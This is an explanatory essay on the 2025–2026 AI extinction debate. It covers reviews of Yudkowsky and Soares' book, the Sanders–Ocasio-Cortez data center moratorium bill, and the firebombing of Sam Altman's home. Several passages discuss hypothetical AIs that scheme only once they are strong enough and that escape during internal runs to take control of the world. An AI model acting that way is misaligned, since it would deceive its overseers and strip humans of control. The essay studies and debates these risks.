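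Alexander complained that the book's story was contrived. Sable, the AI in the story, becomes dangerous because of a new technique for thinking on many chips at once. This replaces the moderates' scenario, in which several AIs improve gradually, with MIRI's, in which one AI suddenly becomes dangerous. If the authors think such a technique is likely, he wrote, this is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have defended it. He had helped with a rival scenario, AI 2027, in which companies catch some early warning signs but hand the economy over to AI anyway because it is profitable, so the AI hardly needs to fight.

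### Whether there is only one try

Collier and Harms argued most about the last premise, that humanity has only one try. Collier wrote that this holds if present AIs are so different from a superintelligence that we can learn nothing from studying them, which would require a sudden jump in ability. If progress is continuous, she argued, people will have more than one attempt. In older writings, MIRI had predicted a sudden jump in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and Collier was astonished that the book gave the idea only two sentences in the introduction.

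Harms answered that the book's argument doesn't depend on rapid self-improvement. Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself very much until it already controls the world, and he said the authors had written the story that way on purpose. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Engineers would know a lot about spacecraft from previous missions but would still have only one try. Researchers can likewise learn something from a weak AI that fails to take over, but they won't have practised on one that could succeed. Some AIs might also start scheming only when they become strong enough to benefit from it. He therefore considers current research insufficient but not irrelevant.

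Collier then withdrew part of her criticism. She agreed that she had been wrong to say the book depended on FOOM, the extreme form of self-improvement, but still thought the story needed a big difference between Sable and earlier systems. A commenter objected that Sable's abilities differ from those of earlier systems mainly in degree. Collier answered that if Sable is only a stronger version of models that researchers have already studied, it is hard to see why what they learned must fail. Someone replied that earlier versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them, and that the technical advances in the book were comparable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

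MIRI still has to explain why the lessons from weaker models must fail, because its explanation so far mostly shows that they may. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a spacecraft that engineers test on Earth and then send to Mars. An AI that can't kill its testers is in a different situation from one that can, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but she objected to the word "will". Harms is right that there may be only one try at the most dangerous step, but it doesn't follow that years of practice on easier steps will leave the chance of success near zero.

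MacAskill thought those easier steps were the crucial period, in which people would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help with the next one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus found the last claim rather bold. Evidence from the past few years slightly supports MacAskill's view. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from village idiot to Einstein in almost no time, and Jeffrey Ladish, who defended the book against Collier, said this had turned out to be quite wrong. Mowshowitz called the extra time a major source of hope, although he expected it to last years, not decades.

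Bensinger wasn't reassured, and said that gradual progress was better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He also recalled that in 2018 Paul Christiano, who did more than anyone to popularise the gradual view, had put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30 percent. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. This is a good reason not to rely on gradual progress. But the cliff comparison holds only if alignment is as hard as MIRI says, which MacAskill disputed.

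### How much certainty the argument supports

One reviewer tried to show how far uncertainty about the premises should lower the estimate. He gave a 90 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence with goals, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, and a 30 percent chance that better methods fail too. He then gave a 40 percent chance that nobody shuts AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly, so the total is

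0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percent. Even someone who gave each step a 90 percent chance of going wrong would get only 59 percent.

This calculation is a useful check on a claim of 98 percent, but its low answer is no more reliable. It depends mainly on two guesses about alignment, and raising both from 30 to 70 percent raises the risk to about 14 percent. Splitting an argument into many steps also tends to produce a low number, because people seldom put any step close to 100 percent, even when the earlier steps make it very likely. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about another critic, who put the risk at 10 to 20 percent and assumed that the outcome would be safe if any step in the argument failed.

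The reviewer who got 2.6 percent called even that risk insane and compared it to putting the world in a car with a ten-year-old driver. Alexander put the risk below 25 percent but thought it was hard to get the chance of the full nightmare scenario in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. He also worried about persuasion, because people hear many frightening claims that would change everything if true, and they usually wait for better evidence. This caution has saved them from some terrible mistakes, though fear of overpopulation still led to the forced sterilisation of millions. It also led them to dismiss COVID when it was still confined to China. He wished the book had explained why AI is more like COVID than like a false alarm.

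### MacAskill's many measures

MacAskill first reviewed the book in a Twitter post that had over 100,000 views. Besides attacking the comparison with evolution, he said a global ban was extremely unlikely, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted people from more practical work. Bensinger took him to be telling governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. He listed the optimistic assumptions this would require, such as even the least careful company behaving responsibly, and doubted that anyone could be more than 90 percent confident in all of them. He wrote that nobody would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

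MacAskill thought the risk of AI takeover was high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, and put his own estimate between 1 and 10 percent. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, meaning many technical and political measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow progress once AI starts to automate AI research. He supported government monitoring of computing power and thought the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. He leaned towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be mildly good, because society would wake up sooner, though he said he often changed his mind about this.

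Buck Shlegeris, who knew MacAskill's views, was shocked by Bensinger's reading. Bensinger admitted that he had been too confident, but still thought most people would read the review as he had. MacAskill partly agreed, conceding that he had worded a sentence about regulation badly and that a reader who didn't know his other work might reasonably miss how alarmed he was.

Once they had cleared this up, they agreed about more than either of them had expected, including that the companies were behaving recklessly. They still disagreed about how much the smaller measures would help. Suppose, hypothetically, that a campaign for a ban has a 5 percent chance of success and that a ban would remove all the risk. If the risk is 20 percent, the campaign reduces it by an average of one percentage point. Easier measures that cut the risk by a quarter reduce it by five points, so they are the better use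 of effort. If the risk is 98 percent and the easier measures can cut it by only a fiftieth, they reduce it by about two points, while the campaign reduces it by an average of nearly five.

Both sides are therefore behaving sensibly if their own estimates are right. MacAskill was right to ask why the authors were so confident that nothing except a moratorium would make a real difference. A MIRI supporter reversed the question and asked why anyone was confident that the smaller measures would be enough. But MacAskill's plan depends on a much weaker claim, that those measures would reduce the risk by more than the alternative would.

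His objections to the ban itself were less convincing. He warned that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, but that is a problem for a ban that covers only some countries, and Yudkowsky and Soares want one that covers them all. Some might evade a real treaty, but they might evade the smaller measures too. He also gave little evidence that campaigning for a ban takes people away from other work, beyond mentioning a rich potential donor who had confused AI safety with stopping AI. Collier claimed that a limit on chips would "tank the global economy", and Harms replied that giving up future growth is not the same as becoming poorer. That is true in the long run, though abruptly ending an investment boom can cause a recession.

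The strongest objection to the proposed treaty was that Yudkowsky and Soares had hardly explained how to get countries to agree to it. They mainly ask leaders to say that they would join if others did, and ask everyone else to protest, vote and talk to people. Alexander compared their plans for monitoring chips to socialists discussing what job each of them will have in the commune after the revolution, though he didn't doubt that the big countries could run such a system if they agreed on it. Piper didn't expect the world to give up what AI promises without proof that a superintelligence was close and uncontrollable. Waiting for proof is too dangerous only if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and she thought the case for that was the weakest part of the book.

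### Which reviewers were distancing themselves

Some reviewers rejected the book's argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to people who said that their company, Mechanize, which wants to automate human work, would help destroy the world. Jacob Aron, who reviewed the book for New Scientist, called its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. These reviewers had never been allies of the book's authors, so they were not distancing themselves. But Barnett and his colleagues did show why allies might want some distance. They wrote that they would answer Yudkowsky because the AI safety community had no standard argument and he was its central figure.

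A larger group, including MacAskill, Collier, Kraus and Marcus, shared the book's fear but rejected its certainty. Marcus listed eight points on which he agreed with the book, including that governments should be more concerned, then explained why he thought things were less bad than its title implies. Kraus ended by warning sceptics not to declare victory, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Both plainly disagreed with the book, but their reviews still made clear that the danger is serious.

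Collier knew that Alexander and Mowshowitz were recommending the book despite their doubts, but she argued that drawing attention to the risk was not reason enough to recommend it. "Details matter," she wrote, because different stories about takeover call for different policies. She advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead. Her public refusal to support the book counts as distancing, since she says in the same review that she worries about superintelligence. But she objected to the quality of the argument and recommended a less polished version of the same view, so she was probably not trying to look respectable.

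MacAskill's Twitter review had more of a distancing effect, whatever he intended. He told a large audience what he rejected but very little about where he agreed, which led Bensinger to mistake him for a supporter of the AI race. Harms and others wanted reviewers to begin by saying that they were also very worried. Aella, a writer whom Mowshowitz acknowledged to be a biased source, compared the reviewers to scientists who respond to a warning about an asteroid by complaining that it is 20 percent slower than the author says. Shlegeris answered that the book's strongest claim was on its cover, so critics were entitled to discuss it. He was right, but MacAskill could easily have added a sentence or two of agreement, which would have prevented a long quarrel.

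The clearest case of distancing is Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, he posted a thread complaining that the book treated doom as a foregone conclusion, blinded people to other risks and left no room for AI's benefits. Mowshowitz thought the thread read like corporate prose and misdescribed the book, whose prediction is conditional. Mowshowitz is hostile to Robinson, and he too thought the book overconfident. Still, the thread fits the practical motives for distancing better than anything Collier or MacAskill wrote, because Robinson represented two organisations with an interest in not seeming to want AI stopped, and the arguments Mowshowitz reports are mostly about tone and respectability.

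Other people recommended the book while disagreeing with parts of it. Alexander called himself a boring moderate with good relations with AI companies, and said he would be comfortable giving the book to ordinary people as an introduction. Wildeford found its claims overconfident and was much more optimistic about AI, but called it "a much-needed missing piece". The physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars despite seeing significant holes in the central argument. His main worry was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising, a problem the book barely discusses. Shlegeris thought the first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third, which proposes the ban.

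Piper and Hashim don't fit neatly into any group. Piper called it a very important book but not a very good one. She compared the split between Yudkowsky and the people who want to study AI as it develops to the mutual dislike between progressive and centrist Democrats, and admitted to being one of the "unbearable centrists". But she concluded that nobody should be allowed to build a superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Hashim mainly complained that the prose was unbearable, but agreed that AI development must stop at some point until people know how to make it safe.

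Some of the reviewers' estimates changed, but the public estimates in September 2026 were still closer to MacAskill's than to Yudkowsky's. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent within a decade alarmed many people, but it was well within the range MacAskill gave when he criticised the book.

### Readers outside the field

Despite the specialists' complaints, the book drew praise from outsiders. Mowshowitz collected its endorsements in an earlier roundup, *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke called it clear and compelling. The actor Stephen Fry wanted to stand over political leaders until they had read it. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, found it sober and readable. Jon Wolfsthal, a former presidential adviser on national security, thought it made a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly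 annihilate humanity.

These quotations come from the book's own website, so they don't show what the average reader thought. The more informative ones include doubts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but admitted that this might be a failure of imagination and thought the proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration. The journalist Matthew Yglesias doubted that superintelligence was close and found the book's solutions unpersuasive, but he recommended the book because he agreed that releasing a true superintelligence with the present level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous.

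Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky but said the reason Yudkowsky was wrong was subtle. He hoped that anyone who thought Yudkowsky was *obviously* wrong wasn't building AI.

The book sold well early, reaching number eight on Apple's nonfiction chart and number two in Britain, and later became a New York Times bestseller. These rankings reflect a launch that the authors' supporters had organised for months, not how many buyers finished the book or changed their minds. David Karsten, a supporter of the book, reminded its fans that most of the people they discussed it with would not have read it. Those people would still know the title, which states the certainty that many reviewers had rejected.

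## The 2026 bill to halt data center construction

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026. A month later, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat in the House, announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. Sanders had proposed such a moratorium some months before the meeting, and critics had called it fringe. The bill gave people who feared extinction from AI a halt that Congress could vote on, but most of its supporters were angry about other things, such as electricity bills.

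### What the bill would stop

The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data center, or upgrading one, once the bill became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the heavy power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Twenty megawatts is enough for roughly ten thousand of the best chips of 2024, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to monitor any cluster of more than eight.

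The bill would let companies keep running existing data centers and training new models in them, whereas the 2023 open letter asked companies to pause training. One LessWrong commenter welcomed the bill but called it "small beer" compared with the actual challenge.

The moratorium has no end date. It lasts until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end it:

- The federal government must approve AI products before release, to ensure that they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
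- Workers must share in the gains from AI, and policies must prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers must not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. They must create union jobs without subsidies, and nearby communities must be able to reject them.

The bill would also ban the export of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. No country has close to all of the required laws, so the ban would at first cover Britain and Japan as well as China.

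The bill's opening findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity and cite the 2023 letter. Most of the other warnings are about jobs. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes restrictions on technology, argued in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that the sponsors had decided on the moratorium first and then collected enough different fears to build support for it. That may be true, but sponsors of most large bills build support the same way.

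### What Congress did with it

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 25 March, the day Sanders announced it. *US SB4214* (2026), an entry on the legislative tracker LegiScan, showed no further action by the end of August. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The same day, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium. But a week later, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a moratorium was "not on the table" when Pallone's committee voted on data centers.

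In September the House instead voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, under which state regulators would consider making the largest data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. Two weeks later Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined other members and members-elect in calling for the moratorium. Their reasons, as reported in the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026), were mostly energy prices, pollution and strain on the grid.

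The bill expires with the old Congress in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and the signature of President Trump, who wants more data centers.

### Leicht's case against a pause

A week after Sanders announced the bill, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and works on international AI policy, published *Press Play To Continue*. He argued that even people who care mainly about catastrophe should oppose a pause because it was bad policy and worse politics.

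He began by arguing that AI development was going unusually well. In his view, a shortage of computing power keeps progress gradual and means only a few easily tracked companies can build the best systems. Several private companies lead the field, rather than one monopolist or a government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He wrote that if governments interrupt this, the industry that replaces it may have none of these advantages.

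Maximalists would dispute the second advantage because they see competition between companies as a large part of the danger. The first advantage is more persuasive, but it also explains why a ban on construction would slow AI down. The risk is an overhang, a sudden leap when the ban ends, which worried participants in the 2023 debate.

Leicht argued that the bill appealed to the populist left and right but to nobody between them. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, had expressed sympathy with its aims. But earlier causes that Sanders and Hawley shared, such as a cap on credit card interest, had made no progress. Leicht predicted that moderates would condemn the moratorium because doing so would be an easy way to show that they weren't against technology.

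Some did, including Mark Warner, a moderate Democratic senator, who called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would help China, according to KSL's *Lawmakers push for AI data center moratoriums as more states consider projects*. Leicht was also right that the bill would not pass in 2026. But the support of Pallone and McGovern, both senior Democrats, shows that he underestimated how far the idea would spread in their party. The alliance of left and right did not appear among the House sponsors. One Transformer reader saw the opposite danger, that slowing AI would become a left-wing cause that a right-wing administration would ignore.

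### What safety advocates would get

If the bill did gain enough votes, Leicht expected the demands of campaigners on jobs, energy and the environment to survive the bargaining, because those campaigners have more members and bigger lobbies than people who worry about extinction. Safety advocates might get a pause without the export ban, or limits on releasing AI but not on what companies do internally.

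The bill had the second of these problems from the start. The Senate text requires approval only for products that a company releases, so a company could build a superintelligence in an existing data center and use it privately. The fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* escapes during this kind of internal run. The House version, however, kept the export ban.

The extinction message also shows signs of fading. In March, Sanders' office listed "the future of humanity" among the things that safeguards must protect. In the corresponding passage of *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez's office listed "long-term economic and social stability" instead. That passage is only a summary, however, and LegiScan lists the two bills as the same.

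Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez differed more clearly when a reporter at the launch asked about competition with China. Sanders hoped that American and Chinese leaders would work together to avoid creating a technology that could destroy humanity. Ocasio-Cortez said the country could continue developing AI once companies supplied their own energy and stopped passing costs to the public. If Congress took her view, it could lift the moratorium without addressing the risk of extinction.

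### A halt in one country

Leicht's best argument was that a halt in the United States alone could be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would move to other countries, where American voters have no influence. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that stayed out could attract the whole industry. Negotiating a treaty would also take years, and politicians facing an election would pass the domestic halt first and promise to deal with the rest later.

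The sponsors included the export ban to encourage other countries to pass similar laws, which would let them buy American chips again. Leicht objected that the ban does nothing about chips already abroad and that supply chains would eventually move. American companies were already building data centers overseas. In 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

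The harm from a national halt would depend on how long it lasted, because American companies would still have their existing data centers and wouldn't lose their lead at once. With no end date and such demanding conditions, it could last a long time.

Many pause advocates accept that one country can't solve the problem, and this argument doesn't apply to their own proposals. MIRI wants a worldwide ban. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a march on the AI companies' San Francisco offices four days before the launch, asks each company to pause only if all the others do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would support a pause on those terms. Leicht replies that neither proposal was before Congress, and that their supporters were lending their enthusiasm to the data center bill, which was.

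### Whether it makes moderates look reasonable

Pause advocates often answer that a bill can be useful even if it fails. Radicals sometimes make their milder allies look reasonable by comparison, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Leicht thought this couldn't happen here because the bill had no milder allies. Senators like Warner rejected the whole idea rather than proposing a gentler pause. Leicht expected that if moderates did borrow something, they would take the popular worry about jobs and leave out extinction.

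Milder proposals have since appeared. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that at least a dozen Democrats backed a ban on data centers on public land. Another bill would require large AI data centers to report their environmental effects; a 2024 version made reporting voluntary. It is hard to credit Sanders with these proposals, because voters' anger about electricity bills would have been reason enough for them. They also fit Leicht's second prediction, since neither deals with extinction.

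But the message did reach some of the new allies. After the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. A partner organisation of Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that led the national campaign against data centers, called for the same ban alongside the moratorium in a Common Dreams opinion article, *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*.

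Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditors, and finally pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find. This is a good plan if the dangers show up gradually. Anyone who accepts MIRI's view that the first serious failure may be the last would expect the narrow laws to come too late. Leicht doesn't accept that view, and he admits that a true believer might reject all his arguments.

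### Where the safety organisations stood

Organised support came mostly from outside AI safety. In June more than 520 organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium in a letter that Food & Water Watch coordinated. In *AAUP Backs AI Data Center Moratorium*, the American Association of University Professors endorsed the bill itself and said a national nurses' union had too.

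Individual safety advocates were often enthusiastic. At Trazzi's march, speakers and protesters were excited to "have Bernie on our side". But Transformer and Understanding AI, which both examined the possible alliance in detail, report no formal position on the bill from MIRI, CAIS, FLI or PauseAI. Yudkowsky and Soares' meeting with Sanders was not an endorsement. Groups that lobby both parties had an obvious reason to be careful, and the bill was neither a worldwide ban nor a conditional pause, but no public statement shows whether those were their reasons.

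The two camps also opposed each other in elections. In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by Brad Carson, a prominent safety advocate, supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bill, ran for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

### The case for joining the opponents of data centers

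Trazzi's march drew about 200 people, and Understanding AI calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a single data center. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. The township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Across the country, more than 25 projects, together worth over $50 billion, were canceled that year after local opposition.

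Transformer therefore argues that safety advocates should give up some control of their message to people like these. For years the advocates relied on private meetings with officials and executives, while industry lobbyists and populists took over the public argument. In one poll, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so advocates may need other causes to get it onto the agenda. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety can match the industry's money only by joining "constituencies who can lend their power together". He thinks lost jobs, surveillance and data centers all result from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power.

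John Sherman, whom CAIS dropped in 2025 over his remark about burning down labs, agrees with McCoy. He has since said he regretted the wording. Extinction is still his main concern, but he wants advocates to take "side roads" and reach out to parents and people who live near data centers.

Leicht told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin the field's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy answered that Congress will legislate anyway and whoever organises voters will shape the result. Both could be right, because staying out of the coalition would not stop it from getting a bad bill passed.

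A harder problem is that some safety advocates disagree with the local opponents' main argument. Nearly two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, but Understanding AI's reporter and some safety advocates think the water problem is greatly exaggerated. Campaigning beside people they believe are wrong would be awkward for those advocates, because their field relies on its reputation for accuracy. The complaint about electricity costs is better founded. Neither group has to endorse everything the other says, though a joint protest can make their views harder to tell apart. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a London march that PauseAI had organised with a left-wing group and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb".

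Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, said that Sanders' talk of extinction was in turn "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think companies exaggerate AI's abilities to sell it. Unions have mostly fought AI through their contracts, and Merchant doubted that the head of the largest union federation could say what AI policy the federation wanted.

Local victories may also do little to slow AI. After residents of Matthews, North Carolina, defeated a data center, the developer proposed a similar one a hundred miles away. A national moratorium would close off that option, which gives safety advocates a reason to prefer it to separate local fights. They would still have to persuade their allies to care about the conditions for lifting it. People in Howell have no obvious objection to requiring federal approval for the systems that companies use internally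 as well as for released products, and that change would matter far more to someone worried about extinction than another year without construction.

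## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It burned part of a gate and hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had been writing about human extinction, and he has pleaded not guilty. Advocates of stopping AI and more moderate safety advocates both condemned the attack. Within days, opponents of both groups argued that people who warn of extinction shared the blame.

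### What the FBI alleges

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), sworn by an FBI agent, alleges that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

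According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama apparently wrote all three parts of the document. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he said he had killed or tried to kill Altman and had to set an example because he was urging others to kill. He also listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman, in case he lived, advising him to take his survival as a sign from God and redeem himself.

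If Moreno-Gama wrote this, fear of extinction was part of his stated motive, and hostile commentators did not invent the connection.

Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. The AI Daily Brief newsletter's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) opened with the "multiple attacks" on Altman but noted further down that the second appeared unrelated. The dispute about extinction rhetoric therefore concerns only the firebombing.

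### The criminal case

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. California prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) names Altman and a security guard as the alleged victims. Moreno-Gama denied all the state charges on 5 May.

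After the suspect's first court appearance, his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Ward said at a later bail hearing that the suspect had been a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, but that his mental health had then declined and he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February.

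The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks to get a gun, drive from Texas and find Altman. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public. Both sides may be right about the facts, because a person with psychosis can still plan for weeks.

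In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They suspected she might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a plot. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him, which is better evidence for the prosecution's claim that he came prepared to kill.

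The court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* that his lawyers said they were not pursuing it for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors will have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

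### His essays and his forum posts

Between January and March 2026, Moreno-Gama published six long essays on Substack. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes from one called "A Eulogy for Man". The essay begins with the familiar argument that building something more advanced than ourselves is reckless, because advanced civilisations have often conquered or exterminated less advanced ones. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for deciding to do it anyway. He then praised the martyr, who dies for his ideas, and the warrior, who is also willing to kill for them.

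Many people who worry about AI would accept the first half of that essay, but the second half doesn't follow from it. Nothing like the second half appears in the MIRI book or the op-ed that critics blamed afterwards. Yudkowsky had asked governments to use force under a treaty, and in 2023 he had explicitly distinguished this from unlawful violence by individuals.

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and posted 34 messages. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he had no other involvement with the group.

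His contact with Stop AI was briefer. He joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" By Stop AI's account, somebody told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both accounts come from groups with a strong interest in minimising the connection, but the groups would gain little by inventing details that are embarrassing and easy for investigators to check.

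### Denials, condemnations and arguments

PauseAI and Stop AI both said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. The Decoder had at first called him a PauseAI follower. Holly Elmore told Goldman that he had used an international server separate from the one her American group organises on. She was travelling to Washington at the time for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Stop AI added that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, including Sam Kirchner, whose alleged threats had led OpenAI to lock down its offices that November.

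PauseAI also condemned the attack without qualification. It wished Altman and his family safety and peace and said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, had no members, so it did not need to deny that the suspect was one. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

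Some individuals addressed people who might be tempted to imitate the attacker. Nate Soares argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who then support it feel like "cowards caving to terrorists". David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, denounced the violence and said it would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, begged anyone considering violence not to do it and said there were "actual ways to help".

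An anonymous commentator who posts as Accelerate Harder objected that condemnations like these rest mainly on the claim that violence is ineffective, which isn't the same as not wanting violence. That fairly describes the arguments by Soares and Krueger that The AI Daily Brief reports, but the statements from PauseAI and Aguirre don't mention effectiveness. Someone who thinks he may have to kill to save humanity has presumably already decided that the usual moral rule doesn't apply to him. Telling him he would be helping the companies might influence him when repeating the rule would not, so people who fear imitators have good reason to say both that violence is wrong and that it is ineffective.

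### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports his post and a milder comment from San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, who asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Marc Andreessen said that people who preach an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He had also called the movement a cult in 2023, when the violence he could point to was Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike.

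Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even if nobody calls for violence. She singled out Yudkowsky's insistence on imminent extinction and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign about humanity not surviving smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but complained that Elmore keeps raising the stakes.

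Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that campaign for a pause as violent extremists. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and risky to dismiss their concerns. In his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

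Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt disagree less than they seem to. Lubrano was classifying groups by what they try to do, while Weiss-Blatt was describing how a message can affect a stranger who hears it, so PauseAI can be peaceful and still have an unstable young man in its audience.

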